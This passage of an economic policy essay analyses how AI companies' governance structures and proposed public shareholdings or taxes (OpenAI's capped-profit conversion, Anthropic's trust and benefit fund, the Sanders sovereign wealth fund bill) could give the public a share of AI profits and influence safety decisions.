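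Investors who put the odds of success at 1 in 100 need a hundredfold return just to break even on average, before accounting for the years they wait for their money. OpenAI was trying to compensate investors for the risk and leave the excess profits from AI to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit held the residual claim on OpenAI's profits. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees would be paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit would receive whatever remained once the others had reached their limits. Each funding round increased the amount that investors could receive before the nonprofit, and lower caps did not protect it if OpenAI raised much larger sums. A $10 million investment with returns capped at 100 times puts $1 billion ahead of the nonprofit, while a $10 billion investment capped at 7 times puts $70 billion ahead.

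Investors also accepted weak rights. They signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing. But it added in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

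### How a cap affects the appetite for risk

A cap on returns doesn't change investors' share of each extra dollar of profit until they reach it, after which they receive nothing more. The cap therefore matters mainly when a company chooses between a moderate success and a small chance of an enormous one.

Suppose investors who care only about their average return have put in 1, and the company can either take a sure 50 or gamble on a 10% chance of 1,000, with nothing if the gamble fails. The gamble is worth 100 on average, so the investors prefer it. If their returns are capped at 100, the gamble is worth only 10 to them on average, so they prefer the sure 50. A cap of 2,000 doesn't affect their choice, because neither option can reach it. They prefer the gamble only if the cap is above 500.

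| Arrangement | Investors, sure sum | Investors, gamble | Nonprofit, sure sum | Nonprofit, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100, excess to the nonprofit | 50 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Cap of 2,000, excess to the nonprofit | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No cap, nonprofit owns 26% of the shares | 37 | 74 | 13 | 26 |

The cap of 100 gives the nonprofit the opposite incentive, since it receives nothing from the sure sum and 90 on average from the gamble. If a failed gamble would also harm the public, the nonprofit, which controls the company, has a financial reason to take the risk, while the investors have one to avoid it. OpenAI's rule about directors' stakes dealt with their personal wealth but did not remove this conflict, so the public had to trust the directors to put the mission ahead of the nonprofit's income.

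With ordinary shares, both sides prefer the gamble, but the nonprofit would also get something from the safe plan, so its income no longer depends entirely on an extreme success.

### How the cap changed

Outsiders had only partial information about later caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It also cites 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. The post concludes that OpenAI should be described as a company that tended to negotiate profit caps with investors, not as a "capped-profit company".

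With a yearly increase of 20%, a cap of 100 would have reached about 250 after five years and 620 after ten. In the example above, investors would have gone back to preferring the gamble in the ninth year, when the cap passed 500. Investors can fairly ask for some increase, since a delayed payment is worth less to them, but 20% is twice the discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used for the windfall clause. If total payouts had grown more slowly than the cap, the nonprofit might never have received anything.

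The original cap had also come within reach. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the caps in October 2025. An investor who bought in when it was worth $5 billion would by then have made about 100 times the investment on paper, ignoring later share issues.

### Shares in place of the excess

OpenAI at first planned to split the business from the nonprofit completely. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and the business would instead become a public benefit corporation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth about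 $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's valuation rises more than tenfold.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the change simplified the company's structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Fortune reported that it also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring. If OpenAI could not have raised enough money under the old rules, it might never have earned anything above the caps on investors' returns.

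Critics thought the public was giving up too much. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and Nobel-winning economists signed *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's earlier plan. They wanted to keep the limit on investors' profits, among other safeguards.

The nonprofit is better off with the exchange only if OpenAI's value stays below a certain level. Let V be the company's total value and C the total that capped investors could claim. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was below C. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26 × V. The two amounts are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74. OpenAI has not published C, but if it is $1 trillion, the shares are worth more than the old claim as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion.

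| Company's value | Excess over capped claims of $1 trillion | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the capped claims were $2 trillion, the break-even value would be $2.7 trillion.

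The promised extra shares would make up for some of the Foundation's loss, but only if OpenAI's value rose tenfold, from $500 billion to $5 trillion. In the example, the Foundation therefore gets no compensation at values between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion. At $5 trillion, OpenAI would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 80% to match the old claim. OpenAI did not say how many extra shares the Foundation would get.

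The table also uses the same company value for both structures. If the caps kept investors away, removing them could make the company more valuable. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $2 trillion with caps and $4 trillion without them. The Foundation's 26% would then be worth $1.04 trillion, slightly more than the $1 trillion it would have received under the old structure.

OpenAI's exchange was the reverse of a windfall clause, because the nonprofit gained in ordinary outcomes and lost in extreme ones. For people who worry mainly about one company capturing a large part of the world's income, the nonprofit gave up the most important part of its claim.

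### Who could hold OpenAI to the cap

The nonprofit held the right to the excess, and its board agreed to give up that right. Schelling pointed out that any promise has this weakness, because the person who receives it can release the person who made it.

Because the nonprofit is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California also officially represented the public. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection", and California's, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose the plan in court. He told Fortune that his office had secured concessions on safety and on how OpenAI would use its charitable assets, along with a commitment to stay in California.

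The main concessions concern control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of profit on questions of safety and security. A safety committee under the Foundation can also block the release of a model. These powers could directly change a decision about a product, whereas the cap, which the attorneys general did not preserve, could do so only indirectly.

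Elon Musk, an early backer who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, also went to court over OpenAI's departure from its original form. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Formal control has limits too. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees.

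### What the Foundation does with its money

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that took these figures from a tax filing. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 0.02% of its assets at the end of the year. It then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation is not classed as a private foundation, so it is not bound by the American law that requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would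 be more than $8 billion in its case.

A slow start is understandable, since the Foundation received its shares only in October 2025 and needed staff who could judge applications. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Still, at its 2026 pace, the Foundation would take about 17 years to approve the $25 billion it announced as an initial commitment.

The OpenAI Foundation's listed priorities include research on diseases and "AI resilience", which means practical protection against AI's risks. ChatGPT users benefit only as members of the public. The foundation's money can pay for defences against harm from AI systems, but it does not make OpenAI test a product for longer.

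Owning shares may even make the Foundation more reluctant to demand a delay. If one reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its end-of-2025 holding, 34 times what it gave away that year. Directors who think the money will cure diseases could reasonably hesitate. The Carlsberg Foundation would likewise lose money on a decision that lowered the value of its brewery.

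### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic does more to separate financial stakes from control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes what the company calls a novel structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

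Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors through a single special share that pays no dividends. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so a delay that cost Anthropic 1% of its value would cost the trust nothing. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a physicist, and the head of a national security think tank.

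Anthropic's seven founders control most other votes through a holding company, which owns another special share. This share also pays nothing, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and new share issues cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the public shareholders' vote. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

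The trust influences products indirectly. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore act mostly by choosing directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and considers the trust a sound governance body that lacks a focus on AI safety. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while most of the staff would side with it.

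### Whether the founders' pledges bind

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. At the IPO price, the pledges were worth about $112 billion, or an average of $16 billion per founder. But they are described in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and no charity could sue for the money.

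The founders would still be under pressure not to withdraw. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares, and they might resent a founder who broke the same kind of promise. The founders also made their pledge in public and repeated it to investors. These pressures may be enough while Anthropic depends on its employees and its reputation, but they would weaken if it no longer did.

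A founder could make the pledge binding by irrevocably transferring the shares to an independent charity. The transfer may have to wait, because an agreement with the banks that handled the share sale restricts the founders from selling for up to a year. They would not need to delay further to keep control of Anthropic. Each founder can give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the public sale and remain a member of the holding company, as Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

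The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Their stake will fall to about 2% if they keep their pledges, or about 0.2% if they give away 98% of their shares, but either way they will still have 50.1% of the general vote. They had relied on a special share for control because their own stakes were small. Chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

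| Body | Claim on profits | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2019 to 2025 | Everything above the capped claims | Controlled it |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26%, with rights to more | Appoints the directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None |
| Anthropic's founders, if they keep their pledges | About 2% | 50.1% of the general vote |

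Giving away the money while keeping the votes makes the founders' other motives more important. In the earlier example, where conscience limits how far an owner cuts care, an owner who gives away 80% of the profit cuts care by 0.2 if they place no value on the gift, but by 0.6 if they value each dollar of it at 50 cents. Anthropic's founders will choose the recipients, so they will probably value the gifts highly. The pledges may greatly benefit their recipients, but they protect users only weakly.

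A smaller financial stake also makes any wish to be first matter relatively more, and outsiders cannot tell from the size of the pledge how strong that wish is.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, which makes the fund a firmer commitment than the founders' pledges. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026 and carry no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund is a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it can give in different ways, including direct payments to particular groups of people. It also says the fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

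This flexibility also weakens outside oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so two attorneys general could demand concessions before it gave up its claim. Anthropic owns its fund and could change its plan without a comparable outside check. When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not say who would oversee it or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

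If the board keeps adding 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value, the fund's eventual size depends on what "every 50%" means. If each step is 50% above the last, a tenfold rise contains five full steps, and the fund would reach 15%. If each step is half of the baseline, a tenfold rise contains 18 steps, and the fund would reach 41%. Either way, provided the board agreed each time, the public's share would grow as Anthropic became more valuable, much as it is meant to under a windfall clause.

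Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges by founders and employees together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit. The founders' pledges are revocable and account for about 8 percentage points of that, so roughly two-fifths of the total could be withdrawn.

### Google's promise of 1%

Google made a similar promise when it went public in 2004. In a letter to prospective shareholders, co-founder Larry Page wrote that Google intended to support a foundation with employees' time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". He hoped the foundation might one day have a greater effect on the world than Google itself.

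Google gave $90 million to a charitable foundation in 2005. It then ran most of its philanthropy through Google.org, a division of the company, which could invest in businesses and lobby more easily than a charity could. Google.org's first head was Larry Brilliant, a physician who had helped to eradicate smallpox. In 2009 a Google executive replaced him and shifted Google.org towards projects that used the company's engineers. Google.org still makes grants, but its effect on the world has always been far smaller than Google's own.

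The wording of Page's promise makes it hard to tell whether Google kept it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and 1% of that is $1 billion. Whether Google gave that much depends on how one values the staff time and free advertising it gave to charities. Nobody outside the company could demand an answer, because Page had described an intention without specifying what form the giving would take.

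Like Google with Google.org, Anthropic owns its fund and chose this form for its flexibility. But Anthropic has already set aside a specified number of shares, so outsiders can at least check whether they are still set aside.

### How AI companies have kept other promises

AI companies have made many voluntary promises about safety, and their record is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the American government, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy a trained AI system, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores partly measure openness, because a company may have good security without disclosing it,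 but a promise that nobody can check gives users little assurance.

A promise about computing power is closer to a promise about profit, because the company has to give up something it badly wants. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised amount. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The researchers had no contract they could enforce, and OpenAI could not use the chips it gave them for its products.

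Anthropic made an even more demanding promise in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, as the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic was unwilling to slow the development of the most advanced models on its own and wanted limits that covered the whole industry. Gan's model provides a reasonable argument for that position, since in it one careful company reduces the risk far less than all of them would together. But Anthropic also had more to lose from a pause. It was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, and it warned in its filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

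## Public shareholdings in AI companies and taxes on their profits

A company can drop a voluntary promise, but it cannot easily recover shares that the government owns or stop paying a tax. Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed using shares or taxes to give the public part of the gains from AI. Most of the plans for shares involve a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets for citizens and may pay them dividends. The plans differ in how the fund obtains its shares, whether those shares carry voting rights, and how the money reaches citizens.

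### From Altman's equity fund to OpenAI's 5%

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain value would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all citizens over 18. People could use the money as they liked, but they could not sell their future payments or borrow against them.

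If a company's original owners bought no new shares, they would own about 78% of it after ten years of the tax and about half after 27. The fund passes its shares on to citizens, so the state would not own the rest. Even if the shares carried votes, each citizen would have very few, and the plan has no way of combining them into a block that could influence the company.

Altman argues that a tax paid in shares aligns the incentives of companies, investors and citizens. Companies can avoid an ordinary profit tax by disguising their profits, delaying them or moving them abroad, whereas everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. But the shares mainly change citizens' incentives. Owning part of OpenAI gives a citizen a reason to hope the company does well, without giving OpenAI any new reason to treat that citizen better.

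Altman acknowledges that the tax could discourage investment. It is charged every year on the value that remains in a company, so managers have a reason to pay cash out to shareholders instead of spending it on growth. He wants a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters cannot keep raising it to give themselves more.

OpenAI revived the idea of a fund in April 2026. Its Public Wealth Fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the proposal does not specify where the fund's first money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists shifting taxes towards capital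 as another of these ideas.

In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the federal government 5% of its shares. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI hoped other developers would give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

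President Trump had already praised the idea in June, when he told reporters that making Americans partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*). The same article mentions that supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. By October Trump sounded less definite, telling *TIME*, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have transferred any shares to the government by early December.

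A government could levy a tax payable in stock rather than wait for a gift. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed one for companies that make generative AI. Such a tax suits AI developers better than most taxes do, because a company with no profits and little spare cash can still issue shares. Bearer-Friend has also proposed using a tax payable in stock to fund reparations to Black Americans, and he expects it to raise at least $1 trillion in less than a year (Roosevelt Institute, 2024).

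Lee Jae-myung suggested something similar in March 2025, three months before he became president of South Korea. He said that if the country produced a company like the chipmaker Nvidia, the public might own 30% of it and depend less on taxes. The company was hypothetical, so nobody had to decide who would give up the 30%.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would take half of every large American AI company. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, or advanced robots.

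Under the bill, companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a federal fund, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's percentage would be halved. The new shares would have to match the existing ones class by class, so founders could not keep the voting shares and give the public the rest.

This rule seems hard to apply at Anthropic. The company could issue a duplicate of its founders' special share, but two shares cannot both carry 50.1% of the vote.

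A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own any part of an AI company. They would be instructed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

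Companies that also have other businesses would need to separate them from their AI business. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, they would have 90 days from the day the bill becomes law. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their search engines, office software and cloud services, so they would struggle to decide in that time which parts belong to the AI business.

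The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend all of it on services, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a dividend.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

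### Taxes to pay for income support

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes support that depends on unemployment rather than on AI companies' profits. If unemployment were roughly 5%, the government might open existing investment accounts to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10%, the priority would be better unemployment insurance. If unemployment rose higher than it has ever been, the government would need new taxes, and might use them for a basic income or turn to public funds and shared equity.

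In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei suggests funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Neither document sets a rate. Linking support to unemployment suits people who have lost their jobs, since they need an income whether or not the company that replaced them makes a profit. It also lets an AI company support the policy without committing to a specific amount. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and it has committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme, or about $1 for each American.

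Others have proposed taxes on AI, and the choice of tax affects what companies do. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI to help people who lose their work to it. Some suggest taking a percentage of pre-tax income, and others suggest taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. In 2017, Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots.

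A tax on profit doesn't change which price is most profitable. A tax on tokens raises the cost of every answer, so users pay more and use the system less. A tax on robots slows automation by making it relatively cheaper to employ people. Taxes on tokens or robots could give workers more time to adjust, but they are poor ways to collect AI rents because they also fall on cheap, useful services that earn hardly any profit.

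| Plan | How the public gets its claim | Votes | How citizens benefit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | Yearly tax of 2.5% of value, paid in shares | Not specified | Shares and cash for every adult citizen | An essay |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left open | Not specified | Returns paid to citizens | A company proposal |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | Gift of shares | Not settled | Perhaps through investment accounts | No completed deal |
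| Sanders's bill | Tax of 50%, paid in new shares | Yes, with board seats | Payments and services, if Congress approves them | Introduced, not passed |
| Anthropic and Amodei | Taxes and investment accounts | None | Income support if unemployment rises | Company proposals |

### How much each person would receive

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The government could sell the shares and pay everyone that amount once, or keep them and pay out 4% of their value a year, which would give each person about $5 annually.

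Including other developers would increase the amount per person, but it would still be small. If Anthropic also gave up 5% of its shares, at the company's $1.75 trillion valuation after its first day of trading, the two stakes together would come to about $383 a person, or $15 a year.

Bernie Sanders's fund is far larger because it would own half of many companies, including makers of chips and robots. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. A 5% payout from $7 trillion would be enough, at $350 billion or $1,029 each, but a 4% payout would provide only $824 each.

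But the fund needs $350 billion in cash to make this payment, and it is not allowed to sell its shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. The private owners of the other half would be entitled to equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

Even profitable companies would find it difficult to pay dividends of 5% of their value each year. If investors pay $30 for each dollar of a company's yearly profit, that profit is 3.3% of the company's value. If the companies paid out all of their profit and kept nothing for new data centres, the fund could pay each person $686. If they paid dividends of 1%, which is closer to what growing technology companies do, each person would get about $206.

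| Fund | Value per American | Payout rate | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $125 | 4% | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $383 | 4% | $15 |
| Sanders's fund, if companies pay low dividends | $20,588 | 1% | $206 |
| Sanders's fund, if companies pay out all their profit | $20,588 | 3.3% | $686 |
| Sanders's fund, as promised | $20,588 | 5% | $1,029 |

Altman estimated in 2021 that his fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and private land, then worth $30 trillion, would double in value, and that the tax would reduce the doubled values by 15%. A levy of 2.5% on the resulting $136 trillion gives 250 million adults $13,600 each. Land accounts for more than a third of that and companies of every kind for the rest, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much could be collected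 from AI companies alone.

AI companies do not yet earn enough profit for an ordinary profits tax to fund large payments to the public. Paying every American $1,000 would cost $340 billion. To collect that much at the present federal rate of 21%, the government would need to tax $1.6 trillion of profit. Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $47 billion in May (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). If the government had taken all of that revenue, before Anthropic paid any of its expenses, each American would have received $138.

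### What a public shareholding changes inside a company

A public stake without voting rights reduces the other owners' share of the company but, like giving away a fixed share of profit, doesn't change what the company chooses to do. Private owners who expect to earn more by releasing a product now than by testing it for another six months will prefer to release it now, whether they own all of the company or 95% of it.

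The Sanders bill would affect investment even if nobody used the fund's votes. After a company first became liable for the tax, it would have to give the fund as many new shares as it issued to investors or staff. Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", which is accurate only for the shares that already existed when the company became liable.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already in the fund, wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Normally its existing owners gain if the project adds more than $10 billion to the company's value. Under the bill, the project would have to add more than $20 billion, because half the new shares would bring in no money. Companies would try to borrow or use their own profits instead, and those that could do neither would build less. Sanders may not see this as a drawback, since he says Americans must be able to slow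 AI down.

If the public's shares carry votes, their effect depends on what the government wants. It might vote to delay a release because it fears an accident, or to bring one forward because it wants bigger payments before an election or fears falling behind China. A government can want to be first as much as a company's founder does. When Trump discussed public stakes in June, he said that the United States was ahead of everyone in AI and that "we want to keep it that way".

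A 5% stake would rarely decide a vote in either case. Half the votes would be enough to block anything that needs a majority, but not to pass it. Sanders said his commission could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, and his bill gives its directors legal protection when they put safety before profit. The bill is therefore the only one of these plans that would let the public change specific decisions about AI products.

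Delaying a product to make it safer would cost the public little. If a delay reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 1%, an annual payout of 5% of the fund would fall by $3.5 billion, or about $10 a person. Many people would accept that for a safer product if somebody explained the choice to them, but a president who wanted credit for the size of the payment might not.

The commission would also own half of every competing developer, an extreme case of common ownership. To protect competition, the bill forbids it to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This should help keep prices down, but it might also stop the commission from telling all the companies to delay a dangerous system together. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduces the risk far less than all of them slowing down together, so the rule could prevent the commission's most useful action.

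### The state as owner and regulator

Critics of public stakes argue that a government will go easy on a company it partly owns. According to Gioino, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this objection to Sanders's bill. OpenAI's offer lends the objection some support, because the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios notes that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision.

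The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes their profits. Out of $100 of profit, the federal government takes $21. A 5% stake would bring it $3.95 of the remaining $79, raising its total share from 21% to about 25%. If a claim to 21% of profits does not stop officials from regulating banks and drug companies, another four percentage points should not make much difference. Under Sanders's bill the total would be 60.5%, which makes it harder to dismiss the concern that the government's financial interest would discourage regulation.

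This calculation understates the importance of a small stake because it omits several things, including the share price. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to figures quoted by Lichtenberg, so it would owe no tax on its profits for that year. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the tax authorities nothing for now, but would immediately reduce the value of a 5% stake by $426 million. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel has risen in value by nearly 400% since August 2025, according to Axios. An administration that can point to such a gain will not want its own officials to reduce it.

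The calculation also leaves out competition between companies. Suppose a safety rule moves $1 billion of profit from OpenAI to an American rival. The government collects $210 million in tax either way, but if it owns 5% of OpenAI, its share of the company's after-tax profit falls by $39.5 million. The stake therefore gives the government a reason to favour OpenAI that a tax on all companies would not. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the bias between them, but the government would still have a reason to favour them over newcomers.

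The greatest danger may be private bargaining, which does not appear in any account of profits. A tax applies under a published rule, but a company may negotiate a gift of shares with officials who are also deciding whether it can release a product. Either side can then link the two subjects without writing anything down. A company that gives away 5% of its shares recovers their value if official goodwill makes the other 95% worth 5.3% more. A company waiting for permission to sell its best product could easily gain that much, so the gift does not show that it cares about the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move".

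*When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compared how government-owned and private facilities in the US, including water utilities and power plants, complied with federal laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The government-owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them when they did.

Their explanation is that a fine hurts a private company's owners, but a public utility can pass it on to taxpayers or customers, so the threat of a fine is weaker. A public utility's managers can also take their complaints to politicians. Neither reason depends on the regulator wanting a dividend. Many of the utilities belonged to local governments, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules, so the regulator usually had no stake in the facility it was inspecting.

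These findings are a poor guide to a 5% stake in a company with private managers, since private shareholders would still bear 95% of any fine. They are more relevant to Sanders's plan, under which the public's fund would bear half of every fine and a commission with allies in Congress might choose half the directors. The bill would separate the commission from whichever agency regulates AI safety, but Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were lenient even when they and the owner belonged to different governments.

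### How owning shares might change voters

A public stake might also influence regulation by changing how voters see AI. Trump said in June that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better". Axios reports that some industry leaders also expect shared ownership to improve AI's image, which is poor in the United States.

In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes people's politics. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, but sent them no political messages. Compared with people who received no assets, the new investors shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. They also became more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to making concessions.

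The holdings were worth roughly $100 or less, so nobody could have gained much by voting to raise their value. Jha and Shayo conclude that the participants did not simply vote for their own financial interests. Owning and trading assets seems to have made them pay attention to something they had ignored.

The experiment suggests that even a $125 stake could affect how Americans vote on AI, though the direction is unclear. People who owned shares in one AI company might follow its fortunes and resent rules that held it back. People with a stake in the whole economy might think harder about what an AI disaster would do to it. In this respect, OpenAI's proposal for a diversified fund is better than its offer of its own shares. A fund that only sent everyone $5 a year might have no effect, because Jha and Shayo's participants had to make trading decisions and most citizens would not.

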